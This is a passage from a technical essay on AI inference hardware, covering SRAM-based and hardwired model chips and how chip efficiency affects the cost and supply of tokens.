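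The simulated chip ran Llama 3.2 3B at 139 tokens per second, compared with a measured 79 on Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and other devices. Some of the speedup comes from memory bandwidth, which is 273 GB per second in the simulation and 205 on the Jetson. Bazzi and colleagues found that cutting the bandwidth to the Jetson's level slowed decode by a factor of 1.14, which would reduce the speedup from 1.76 to about 1.5. At 4 bits the model takes up about 1.6 GB, so the simulated bandwidth limits decode to about 170 tokens per second, and the chip reached about four-fifths of that.

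Across five models, the accelerator alone produced 55 to 181 tokens per joule, but only 10 to 38 with the DRAM's energy included. The Jetson computers produced 2 to 8 tokens per joule, although those measurements also include their CPUs and other parts. The study's headline average of 173 tokens per joule appears to leave out the DRAM.

Measurements of commercial chips are rare. In *Characterizing and Optimizing Realistic Workloads on a Commercial Compute-in-SRAM Device* (2025), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested a chip from GSI Technology, which employs one of them. The chip has two million one-bit processors, each attached to 24 SRAM cells, and builds arithmetic from simple logical operations. The main test was document search, which many systems run before a language model answers a question. Software represents the question and each passage as lists of numbers, and the chip compares the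 question's list with every passage's list.

Searching 200 GB of documents, represented by 2.4 GB of numbers, took 84 milliseconds. The system was about as fast as one using an Nvidia A6000 GPU, and its search used 54 to 118 times less energy, depending on the size of the collection. These energy figures exclude the language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote the answers on a separate GPU. Answers began at most 1.75 times sooner than when a conventional processor did the searching, so users would notice a smaller difference than the one in search times.

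Part of this system was simulated as well. The researchers replaced the board's real memory, which supplies 23.8 GB per second, with a simulated HBM stack that supplies around 400 GB per second. Loading the numbers took 6 milliseconds in the simulation but would take about 100 on the actual board, more than doubling the search time. At 23.8 GB per second, the board could decode a model with 8 billion 4-bit weights at no more than six tokens per second.

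Chong and colleagues avoid DRAM by storing a model's fixed weights in analog arrays and using digital SRAM arrays only for small sets of extra weights that adapt the model to a task. In simulation, this design produced 9.85 tokens per joule when serving Llama 2 13B to one user, 25 times as many as an H100 running without batching, which is when the GPU is least efficient. Even with one cell per weight, the model would need about 190 chips of 228 square millimeters, or more than half a wafer of silicon, and most of the chips would be idle at any moment.

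### Holding the whole model in SRAM

Several companies now sell chips that can hold a model's weights in SRAM instead of streaming them from DRAM. Groq and Cerebras place the SRAM beside conventional arithmetic units, while d-Matrix uses digital compute-in-memory. On all of these chips, the weights travel at most a short distance.

Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) reports that Cerebras's WSE-3 has 44 GB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 21 million GB per second, about 6,000 times that of an H100. Nvidia, which now sells Groq's chips alongside its own GPUs, lists 500 MB and 150,000 GB per second for each Groq 3 chip. d-Matrix (2025) lists 2 GB and the same bandwidth for its Corsair card. The last column shows how many of each would be needed to hold the 336 GB of DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits, not counting caches.

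| Hardware | Fast memory | Bandwidth | Complete reads per second | Needed for 336 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 GPU | 80 GB (HBM) | 3,350 GB/s | 42 | 5 GPUs |
| d-Matrix Corsair card | 2 GB (SRAM) | 150,000 GB/s | 75,000 | 168 cards |
| Groq 3 chip | 0.5 GB (SRAM) | 150,000 GB/s | 300,000 | 672 chips |
| Cerebras WSE-3 wafer | 44 GB (SRAM) | 21,000,000 GB/s | 477,000 | 8 wafers |

A user of these machines can get very fast output without sharing a batch with anyone. Nvidia reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, measured 3,400 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, with prompts of 100,000 tokens. This was four times faster than the nearest competitor, which was probably a Cerebras system, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026).

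Even so, 3,400 tokens per second is far below the decode speed that memory bandwidth allows. A Groq rack of 256 chips has a combined memory bandwidth of 40 million GB per second, enough to read Gemma's weights more than a million times per second at 8 bits. Most of the 0.3 milliseconds per token probably goes to passing results between chips and working through the layers in order.

Both companies have therefore worked to reduce communication delays. Groq's compiler schedules in advance when each chip will compute and when each piece of data will cross each link. The chips don't have to coordinate while running or wait for unpredictable traffic, so hundreds of them can work like one large processor. Cerebras avoids many of the links by keeping a whole wafer as one chip. Factories print a wafer in rectangles of at most 26 by 33 millimeters and normally cut them apart, but Cerebras runs wiring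 across the gaps. Stratechery notes that it is hard to make whole wafers that work well enough to sell, which raises the price.

d-Matrix projects 30,000 tokens per second for a rack running Llama 3 70B, at 2 milliseconds per token. That works out to about 60 users at 500 tokens per second each. The figures, from d-Matrix, are preliminary.

Sharing this much hardware among many users would spread its cost, but each user's cache also needs memory. Eight Cerebras wafers holding DeepSeek-V3 have 16 GB to spare, enough for one 128,000-token conversation, whose cache takes 9 GB. Three Groq racks have 48 GB to spare, enough for five such conversations. With so few users, most of the SRAM would also sit idle, since each token uses only about 6 percent of the model's weights.

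### Models outgrow the chip

Ma and Patterson think chips that rely on SRAM alone are insufficient. They say the approach was plausible when Groq and Cerebras were founded about a decade ago, but language models soon outgrew on-chip memory and both companies had to add external DRAM. The largest open-weight models support their argument. Kimi K3 takes up about 1,490 GB in a common 4-bit format, which would fill the SRAM on 34 Cerebras wafers or nearly 3,000 Groq chips.

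A Groq 3 rack now comes with 12 TB of DDR5 alongside its 128 GB of SRAM. If the DDR5 were in ordinary 64 GB modules, its total bandwidth would be about 9,600 GB per second, less than half that of a single Rubin GPU. The DDR5 can hold large models, but a model that read its weights from it for each token would lose the speed of SRAM. d-Matrix's cards also have DRAM for models that don't fit in their SRAM.

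d-Matrix's next chip moves further away from SRAM. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes Raptor, which has a processor bonded on top of a custom DRAM die, an example of the processing-near-memory that Ma and Patterson favor. A card holds 32 GB and reads 100,000 GB per second, so 11 cards could hold DeepSeek-V3, compared with 168 of the current ones. Moving a bit between the two dies takes 0.37 picojoules, measured on working silicon. At that rate, moving the 18.5 GB that DeepSeek-V3 reads for each token would take about 0.05 joules.

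Heat from the processor makes DRAM cells leak charge faster, so at 105°C the memory has to refresh them eight times as often as usual. d-Matrix divided the die into unusually small banks, which limits refreshing to 1.37 percent of the bandwidth. The company's speed figures, including 988 tokens per second per user on Kimi K3, are still projections.

### Dividing the work with GPUs

SRAM chips can share the work of running a model with GPUs. Nvidia pairs Groq 3 racks with Rubin GPUs, which do the prefill and keep the users' caches in HBM. During decode, the GPUs also handle attention, which reads those caches, while the Groq chips multiply by the weights they hold. The SRAM can then be used almost entirely for weights, so the number of users no longer depends on how much SRAM the weights leave free.

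This arrangement needs very fast communication because the two kinds of chip take turns within every layer. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, so each token would cross between the chips about 120 times. At 1,000 tokens per second, each crossing and the computation after it would together have to take about 8 microseconds. Nvidia keeps both kinds of chip busy by dividing users into small groups, so that the GPUs can work on one group while the Groq chips work on another.

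Speculative decoding needs much less communication because the GPU and Groq racks each keep their own caches and exchange only draft tokens. A model the size of Gemma 4 31B takes about 16 GB at 4 bits, a small fraction of one Groq rack's memory, so it could draft for a much larger model on the GPUs. This avoids the capacity problem, but the speed depends on how often the large model accepts the drafts.

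d-Matrix (2026) likewise recommends GPUs for prefill and its own cards for decode, and says that combining different kinds of processor can make responses more than ten times faster. These pairings answer Ma and Patterson's objection for caches, but only partly for weights. If the Groq chips do all the multiplications by weights for DeepSeek-V3, they still have to hold almost all of its 336 GB.

According to Nvidia figures reported by ServeTheHome, adding Groq's SRAM chips to GPUs raises the top speed per user by up to five times, but total output per watt falls as the Groq chips take on more of the work. GPUs alone remain more efficient when users can wait. Stratechery expects agents running unattended to do most AI work eventually, and considers memory capacity more important than speed for that work. Nvidia disagrees, arguing that agents need fast decode because they work through long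 chains of steps and small delays add up.

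## Chips built for a single model

An SRAM cell needs six transistors to hold one bit because the chip has to be able to rewrite it. If a chip will only run one model, its designers can fix the weights in read-only memory (ROM) during manufacture, and a single ROM transistor can hold a bit or more. Taalas, a Toronto start-up whose founders came from the AI chip company Tenstorrent, has taken this idea furthest. Its HC1 chip can run only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

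### How weights become wiring

According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), which draws on an interview with the company, one transistor in HC1 both stores a 4-bit weight and multiplies by it. Taalas says the circuit is fully digital but keeps the details secret. Its patent filings suggest a likely method. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so each input has only 16 possible products. A shared bank of multipliers can compute all 16 once and put them on 16 wires. Each weight is then a transistor connected to the wire that carries the right product. For example, a transistor for a weight of 5 connects to the wire for 5 times the input, which carries 15 when the input is 3. Adders then total the selected products.

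HC1 keeps the key-value cache in SRAM on the same chip, along with small adapters made by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a model without altering its original weights. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of weights, a typical adapter consists of two 4,096 × 16 matrices. The chip multiplies the input by both and adds the result to the output of the fixed matrix. The adapter has 131,000 weights, less than 1 percent as many as the 16.8 million it modifies. It can teach a model a format or a specialized task, but it can't turn an old model into a new one.

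The amount of SRAM on the chip limits how long a conversation can be. HC1 has 53 billion transistors, and the weights take up at least 8 billion of them. Even if all the others were SRAM, they would hold less than 1 GB, or about 7,000 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B's cache at 16 bits. The real limit must be lower, since the adders and control circuits need transistors too.

### What HC1 achieves

TSMC makes HC1 on a 6-nanometer process. The chip measures 815 square millimeters, close to the largest a factory can print, and holds about 10 million weights per square millimeter, ten times as many as TSMC's 3-nanometer compute-in-memory array. Ljubisa Bajic, the chief executive of Taalas, writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that HC1 generates 17,000 tokens per second for each user. To match that speed, a conventional processor would have to fetch 4-bit weights at 68,000 GB per second, three times the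 memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU.

In Taalas's own comparison, reported in Werner's *Taalas HC1* (2026), Nvidia's B200 reached 353 tokens per second on the same model. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* lists about 2,000 for Cerebras and about 600 for Groq. Taalas ran the HC1 and B200 tests itself, with prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens each, and took the other companies' results from Artificial Analysis. Anyone can try the chip through a public chatbot, but nobody had published independent tests about three weeks after the February 2026 launch, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*.

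The HC1 card draws about 200 watts, or roughly 0.012 joules per token at full speed. Just reading this model's weights from a phone's memory takes twenty times as much energy. The cost claims are harder to assess. Bajic writes that HC1 costs one-twentieth as much to build as the current state of the art and uses a tenth of the power, but he doesn't show how he worked out either figure. The Kaitchup, whose author has worked for Taalas as a contractor, compares a cost of $0.0075 per million tokens with the $0.10 that Cerebras charged in February 2026. This appears to compare one company's cost with another's price, which also has to cover profit and idle time.

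At 17,000 tokens per second, a card produces 61 million tokens an hour, so $0.0075 per million tokens implies a total cost of about $4,000 a year for a card running continuously. A card that is busy a fifth of the time would cost nearly 4 cents per million tokens. The 48-fold speed advantage over the B200 overstates any difference in cost, because it compares speeds for one user and leaves out the GPU's gains from batching.

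HC1 also runs a degraded version of the model. Chipmakers had not settled on standard low-precision formats when Taalas began its design, so the company used its own mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights. Bajic acknowledges "some quality degradations relative to GPU benchmarks." The Kaitchup, whose writer worked on the quantization, calls it very aggressive for Llama 3.1 and says it clearly affects quality. Neither gives test scores, so it is hard to tell how much quality the model lost. The next generation, HC2, will use a standard 4-bit format.

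### Larger models and HC2

A factory prints each layer of a chip through a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern, and an advanced chip needs dozens of masks. Taalas says it changes only two metal layers to put a new model on HC1. It also says a customer can go from finished weights to working cards in two months.

Larger models have to be spread over multiple chips. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, so it would need 84 chips at HC1's 8 billion weights each. Taalas expects its next generation of chips to hold 20 billion each, which would reduce the number to 34, about a twentieth of the Groq chips needed to hold the model in SRAM. Paresh Kharya, the company's vice president of products, told The Next Platform that even models with trillions of weights would need only a few tens of chips. But Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need 140 at 20 billion weights per chip.

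According to The Kaitchup, the figure of 12,000 tokens per second per user for DeepSeek-R1 on Taalas chips comes from a simulation. AIBars' *Toronto's Taalas Breaks Cover With a Hardwired AI Chip* reports it as a demonstration on 30 HC1 chips, which can't be right because those chips hold only 240 billion weights, a little over a third of the model. Thirty chips would need to hold about 22 billion weights each, so the simulation probably assumed second-generation chips.

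At that speed, each chip would have less than 3 microseconds per token to compute its share of the layers and pass the result to the next chip. For comparison, SemiAnalysis reports a little over 700 tokens per second for a single user of DeepSeek-R1 on Jalapeño, OpenAI's programmable inference chip. The simulation put the cost at 7.6 cents per million tokens. With one user at 12,000 tokens per second, that is about 11 cents an hour per chip, a quarter of what the HC1 figures imply. The simulation must therefore assume much cheaper chips or a chain that processes several users' conversations at once.

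In February 2026, Taalas planned to put a mid-sized reasoning model on its first-generation design by spring and to deploy a frontier model on HC2 in the winter. AMD has since bought the company but has not said which products will use the technology or when they will go on sale, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026).

### A chip that can't change its model

Developers often replace their models within months, and the owner of a single-model chip can't install the replacement. DeepSeek, for example, updated V4-Pro in August 2026. Chips ordered for the earlier version in May, when SemiAnalysis was testing it, would have arrived in July, a month before the update. Changing two metal layers doesn't help someone who already owns the chips. In Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference*, the analyst Manoj Chandra Jha advises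 companies to treat the chip and the model as one asset with a short life, since both lose their value together. AMD expects GPUs to keep most of the market because they can run new models, according to DonanımHaber's *Nvidia'dan 48 kat daha hızlı! AMD, yapay zeka modellerini silikona taşıyor*.

The usual reply is that many jobs need only a fixed level of ability. Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester, also quoted by Network World, suggests customer service, fraud detection and industrial vision as suitable uses. A model that sorts customer complaints well enough today will probably do so next year, and a company that has tested it carefully may prefer to keep it unchanged. The Next Platform adds that people get attached to particular models, and that some complained when OpenAI moved them to GPT-5.

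The reply works for these jobs, but it leaves out what GPU owners gain from better models. New small models often match older, larger ones, so when a job needs only a fixed level of ability, a GPU owner can switch to a smaller model and pay less for the same work, while the owner of a hardwired chip can't. A single-model chip therefore needs either a cost advantage large enough to last through several rounds of model improvement or a user who needs its speed.

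### Repaying the masks

*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates what it costs to change a model that is hardwired into chips. The paper presents a machine designed for GPT-oss 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. If every weight had its own multiplier, the machine would need 176,000 square millimeters of silicon, divided among more than 200 chips. Each chip would hold different weights and need its own set of masks. At about $30 million a set on a 5-nanometer process, the masks would cost more than $6 billion.

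Their design puts the weights in the wiring instead. Each circuit that computes one output number has 16 regions, one for each value a 4-bit weight can take, and a wire carries each input to the region that matches its weight. The region adds up its inputs and multiplies the total by that weight once. If the inputs are 2, 5 and 1 and their weights are 3, 3 and 4, one region computes 3 × (2 + 5) = 21, another computes 4 × 1 = 4, and the output is 25. The full circuit does 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. The machine shrinks to 16 chips, which share 60 of their 70 masks because only the upper layers of wiring differ. Liu and colleagues estimate one-time costs of $184 million for the first version and $44.3 million for each later change of weights.

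In simulation, the machine produced 249,960 tokens per second, a reported 5,555 times the output of an H100. That implies only 45 tokens per second for the H100, about what it might give a single user. With large batches, LMSYS got around 2,800 tokens per second from each H100 on the much larger DeepSeek model. At that rate, each hardwired chip matches the output of fewer than six H100s, though it uses much less energy.

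Changing ten masks on each of 16 chips for $44.3 million works out to about $280,000 per mask. At that rate, Taalas's two masks would cost roughly $550,000, and perhaps less on its older process. How quickly a buyer recovers this cost depends on the number of cards and the saving per million tokens compared with the alternative. Based on HC1's claimed cost, the saving is roughly 9 cents against Cerebras's price, but it could be closer to 1 cent against a GPU serving large batches. The table assumes that the cards are always busy.

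| Saving per million tokens | Time to repay the masks, 100 cards | Time to repay the masks, 1,000 cards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 cents | 6 weeks | 4 days |
| 1 cent | 1 year | 5 weeks |

Cards that are busy a fifth of the time would take five times as long. For a small model with steady demand, the masks are a modest expense. The cards are a bigger risk. If HC1's claimed cost assumes four years of use and the owner retires the model after one year, the cost per million tokens rises from $0.0075 to about $0.03.

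Large models need many more masks because each chip holds a different part of the weights. DeepSeek-R1 on 34 chips would need 68 new masks, costing about $19 million. Kharya's rule of thumb, that training a model costs 100 times as much as customizing the chips, gives a similar figure of $10 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. The cost per token is low only if the chips are used heavily. One of Liu and colleagues' machines would produce about 7.9 trillion tokens running continuously for a year. With a new model every year, the new masks would add $5.60 to the cost of each million tokens if the owner had one machine, and about 6 cents if it had 100. Liu and colleagues estimate that their design would produce 12.65 times as much output per dollar as H100s, or 8.57 times as much if the model changed every year.

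### Weights with three values

Smaller models fit on chips that could go in a phone or robot. *TOM* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed for BitNet-2B, a model trained from the start with weights of only −1, 0 and +1. Multiplying an input by one of these weights flips its sign, gives zero or leaves it unchanged. The chip stores +1 as the bits 01, −1 as 10 and 0 as 00. Design software converts the table of weights into logic gates that produce the ones. The zero bits, about 70 percent of BitNet's total, need no gates.

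In simulation on a 7-nanometer process, the chip took up 56.9 square millimeters and produced 3,306 tokens per second on 5.3 watts. A model's layers always run in the same order, so the chip powers only the ROM for the layer in use and the next one. With all its ROM switched on, it would draw 25.8 watts. Guan and colleagues also cite an earlier design, ROMA, that holds Llama 3 8B in ROM at 2 bits per weight and produces more than 20,000 tokens per second. ROMA's speed makes HC1's easier to believe, but the ROMA chip would be over 500 square millimeters, far too large for a phone.

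TOM can handle only 1,024 tokens of context, and the SRAM for this takes up about a quarter of the chip. That area grows in proportion to the context, so 8,000 tokens would need about 110 square millimeters, more than the whole main processor of a recent iPhone. In *BitROM*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose keeping the cache in DRAM built into the processor chip. Their ROM stores two three-valued weights per transistor. They calculate that earlier designs for computing in ROM would need more than 1,000 square centimeters for a model with 7 billion weights, over 120 times the area of HC1.

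Guan and colleagues expect the model in ROM to change only when the hardware does, perhaps yearly, with adapters in SRAM to customize it and correct errors in the meantime. This suits phones better than data centers, since people replace their phones every few years. But the plan depends on the researchers' view that small models are approaching their limits. If small models keep improving, people with ordinary phones could download a better one, while people whose phones have the model in ROM would have to buy a new phone to get it.

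## How much of a chip's efficiency reaches the price of a token

Chipmakers often advertise energy savings of ten or twenty times. To estimate what such a saving does to the cost of a token, it has to go into this formula:

cost per token = hourly cost of hardware, power and hosting ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × share of time busy)

The hourly cost of hardware is its purchase price spread over its working life. Saving energy reduces the cost of power directly and the cost of hosting somewhat, but it doesn't change the purchase price, which is the largest cost.

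### One rack, term by term

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack is a good example because its costs are unusually well documented. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts its price at $3.1 million for a large cloud company, or $3.9 million with networking and storage. Epoch AI models a one-gigawatt American data center full of these racks and counts 24 percent of the equipment's price as a cost each year, about the same as the yearly payments on a five-year loan at 6 percent interest. At that rate, the $3.1 million comes to $1.18 per hour for each of the rack's 72 GPUs.

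Epoch assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and that machines draw 71 percent of their rated power on average. Cooling and electrical losses add another 14 percent. Power accounts for about $590 million of the $8.5 billion total annual cost. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* adds that the site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, and that servers make up 60 percent of the total cost. The network and building figures below are approximations based on those totals. The last column divides up the $1.86 per GPU-hour that SemiAnalysis estimated for the GB200 in July 2026.

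| Part of the cost | Per year, 1 GW site | Share | Per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $5.1 billion | 60% | $1.12 |
| Network | $0.7 billion | 8% | $0.15 |
| Buildings, cooling, grid connection | $1.8 billion | 21% | $0.39 |
| Electricity | $0.6 billion | 7% | $0.13 |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and other | $0.3 billion | 4% | $0.07 |

Throughput depends on the model and on the speed each user gets. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* covers Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that uses 32 billion of its trillion weights per token. When each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and each user gets 64 tokens per second, a million input and output tokens combined cost 5.8 cents. That works out to about 8,900 tokens per second from each GPU. At 141 tokens per second per user, the batches are much smaller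 and the cost rises to 70 cents.

These figures assume that the GPUs are never idle. *From Chips to Grids*, a report from the European think tank interface, puts typical utilization in clusters with many customers at 30 to 40 percent. A GB200 that is busy 35 percent of the time produces tokens at about 17 cents per million instead of 5.8. Doubling its busy time would lower that cost as much as replacing it with a chip twice as fast at the same price.

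The equipment's working life matters nearly as much. In Epoch's model, the annual cost rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. A machine with the same price and speed as a GB200 that used no electricity but needed replacing after three years would cost more per token than the GB200. This is a serious problem for chips that can run only one model.

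### Why operations per watt are a poor guide

TSMC's best compute-in-memory array reaches 234 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W). A GB200 GPU is rated at 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and 1,200 watts, or about 8 TOPS/W, which is nearly thirty times lower. This ratio overstates the potential energy savings because arithmetic uses only a small part of the GPU's energy.

If multiplying by the weights took no energy, a Kimi K2.6 token would be only about 0.2 percent cheaper. Each token takes about 64 billion of these operations, which use 0.01 joules at the 0.16 picojoules per operation that Dayo and colleagues assume. A GPU that draws 1,200 watts and produces 8,900 tokens per second uses 0.135 joules per token. The rest goes to reading memory, moving data between chips and powering idle circuits. GPUs account for only about 40 percent of an AI data center's power,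 according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so the weight multiplications use about 3 percent of the site's electricity. Electricity is 7 percent of the cost of a token. Including the arithmetic for attention would raise the saving, but probably not above 1 percent.

Users who run a model alone gain more, since they can't split the work of reading the weights with other users, but the array's rating still excludes most of the machine. In the EdgeCIM simulations, most of the accelerator's apparent efficiency disappeared once the DRAM's energy was included. The rating also depends on the number format. An 8-bit multiplication is equivalent to four 4-bit ones, so an array rated on 4-bit numbers loses roughly three-quarters of its TOPS/W on 8-bit numbers.

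A peak rating also assumes that every multiplier is busy in every cycle, which even mature products don't achieve. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a simple model of inference to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia GPUs. In the best fit, the GPUs reached 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure also reflects time that the chips spend exchanging data.

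Much of the shortfall is in software. SemiAnalysis got about 1,000 tokens per second from an Nvidia B300 GPU running DeepSeek-R1 without wide expert parallelism, separate prefill and decode, or speculative decoding. On the same GPU, adding the first two techniques raised that to about 8,000, and adding speculative decoding raised it to about 14,000. A new chip that is ten times better on paper could lose to a GPU if it lacks equivalent software.

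### The most that an energy saving can do

If energy makes up a share *s* of the cost and a new chip uses *k* times less of it, the cost falls by

*s* × (1 − 1/*k*)

If electricity is 15 percent of the total cost, a chip that uses one-twentieth as much energy lowers that cost by 0.15 × 0.95, or about 14 percent. A chip that used no energy would lower it by only 15 percent. A 15 percent share is realistic where electricity is expensive. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that electricity for a gigawatt costs $1.3 billion a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which would be about 14 percent of the total in Epoch's model. At Epoch's own electricity price, the share is 7 percent.

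Companies also size buildings, cooling and grid connections according to power, so a new site for more efficient machines would be cheaper to build. The last row of the table includes that saving. The right-hand column covers the more likely case, in which only the GPUs are replaced and the rest of the site draws as much power as before.

| Costs that shrink with power | Whole site uses 20 times less | Only the GPUs use 20 times less |
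|---|---|---|
| Electricity, at 7% of the total | 7% cheaper | 3% cheaper |
| Electricity, at 15% of the total | 14% cheaper | 6% cheaper |
| Electricity and buildings, at 28% of the total | 27% cheaper | 11% cheaper |

Larger cost reductions have to come from more tokens per dollar of hardware. McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* compares 13 technologies and projects that stacking chips with direct copper bonds could cut the cost per token by 80 to 90 percent, while custom inference chips could cut it by 70 to 80 percent. Quantization and pruning, which removes weights that contribute little, could cut it by 85 to 95 percent on existing GPUs. The comparison includes processing in memory, but not among the four most promising technologies. These are a consultancy's projections, and providers that use 4-bit weights already have part of the saving from quantization and pruning.

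### When power is the limit

The calculation changes for a company that can't get more electricity. Power limits how many machines its site can run, so saving power on each one lets it run more of them, and output rises in proportion to the tokens the whole site produces per watt. The company still has to buy the additional chips, but it can sell more tokens from a building and grid connection it already has.

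A more efficient chip raises a site's output by much less than the chip's own efficiency gain. If GPUs draw 40 percent of a site's power and new ones do the same work with a twentieth of the energy, each unit of output needs 62 percent of the power it did before. The site can then produce 1.6 times as much with the same power, although the GPUs are 20 times as efficient. For Nvidia's Rubin, Ibarra and colleagues found a somewhat larger lead per megawatt than per dollar, so Rubin is worth more to a company short of power than to one short of money.

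Sellers of computing capacity say power is scarce. In October 2026 the cloud company Nebius said rental prices per megawatt were rising faster than it had expected (Ko, 2026, *"AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*). The same article quotes SpaceX's finance chief, who put the price of capacity slightly above $50 per watt. In Epoch's model, a watt of GB200 capacity costs about $8.50 a year, including 60 cents for electricity. If SpaceX's price is for one year, the margin is more than $40 per watt. If it covers five years, the margin is about $1.50 per watt a year, still more than twice the electricity cost.

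According to interface, large clusters often don't use all the grid capacity they have contracted for, so some sites could raise output by keeping existing machines busier.

### What has driven past price falls

Token prices have fallen much faster than hardware costs. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how fast the price of a fixed level of performance fell between April 2024 and October 2025. They multiplied each model's archived token price from the cheapest provider by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark, because a reasoning model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to run if it uses many of them. They kept only the models that improved on earlier ones in score or price, then fitted the logarithm of the price to the score and the date to estimate the yearly fall in price at a constant score.

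| Benchmark | Yearly price fall, all models | 90% range | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6 times | 3.2 times |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7 times | 3.3 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 | – | – |

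The researchers summarize this as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. The software benchmark covers too few models to be sure that prices fell at all. Open-weight models give a better measure of technical progress, because any company can sell access to them and competition should keep prices near cost. Hardware for a given level of performance got about 30 percent cheaper each year, which accounts for a 1.4-fold fall. Dividing by 1.4 leaves a fall of about threefold a year from better algorithms.

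On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for slightly less than a quarter of the fall in token prices for open-weight models on GPQA. Its real contribution is probably larger, because the "algorithmic" part includes everything except the general trend in hardware prices, and some of the improvements it counts need new hardware. For example, running 4-bit weights at full speed requires chips with 4-bit arithmetic, and wide expert parallelism works best on racks with fast links.

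The fast price falls also depend on buyers switching models. Among all open-weight models, including those that are poor value, prices on GPQA fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, which is compatible with no change. Prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest scores and only 1.7 for the lowest. The cost of running the benchmarks on new models stayed level or rose, as developers released larger models that reason at greater length.

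Epoch AI found that prices fell faster in an earlier period, April 2023 to March 2025. The declines ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year across six benchmarks, and the price of matching the original GPT-4 on science questions fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Phi-4 scored higher for 12 cents. Phi-4 is small enough to be cheap to run on any hardware. Epoch noted that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower estimates to counting tokens per task, using later data and including almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

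Prices fall more slowly for buyers who stay in the same tier of the market. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that token prices have fallen about 600-fold since 2020, but that the price of economy models halves every 1.1 years (a 1.9-fold fall each year) and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years (1.6-fold). The models in each tier also improve, so buyers get more capability at a lower price.

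### Why cheaper production may not mean cheaper tokens

If demand exceeds what the world's chips can produce, buyers bid prices up regardless of production costs. A May 2026 article that Epoch AI published as its authors' own view estimated how close the market was to that point.

The authors assumed that every GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million GPUs, was running Kimi K2.6 at a minimum of 35 tokens per second per user. Like Erdil, they timed each step by whichever was slower, arithmetic or memory. Providers can fill idle arithmetic capacity during decode with other users' prefill, so a rack's output keeps rising until it serves about 870 users at once. Speculative decoding raises output further. They calculated a little over 600,000 output tokens per second for a GB200 rack, then cut that to 400,000 to match the benchmark runs. For all the GPUs together, they estimated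 20 billion output tokens per second if requests had 8,000 input tokens, 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000.

The demand estimate was based on software engineers, who use AI most heavily. If every engineer who uses AI daily used as much as those at Meta or Apple, total demand would be 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. Supply was therefore ample for short requests but potentially insufficient for coding agents with long histories. The bigger concern was that demand was growing faster than supply. Arithmetic capacity was growing 3.4 times a year and memory bandwidth 4.1 times, while the tokens processed by Google and by all providers together were growing about 10 times. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples each year, so a new chip that tripled the world's output would offset about one year of that increase.

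These estimates are very uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind the demand figures are. A token in a search summary from a small model uses far less hardware than one from a frontier model, so a tenfold increase in tokens may require a much smaller increase in chips. Falling prices also caused some of the growth in tokens.

Supply may be lower than Epoch estimated. SemiAnalysis's cost figure for Kimi K2.6 implies that a rack produces about 70,000 output tokens per second, less than a fifth of Epoch's 400,000, though SemiAnalysis's figure is for 64 tokens per second per user and Epoch's is for 35. If other racks produce no more than that, estimated supply falls from 20 billion to about 4 billion, the top of the demand range. In October 2026 Epoch estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models,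 or billions on efficient open ones. The choice of model therefore matters more than any of the other assumptions.

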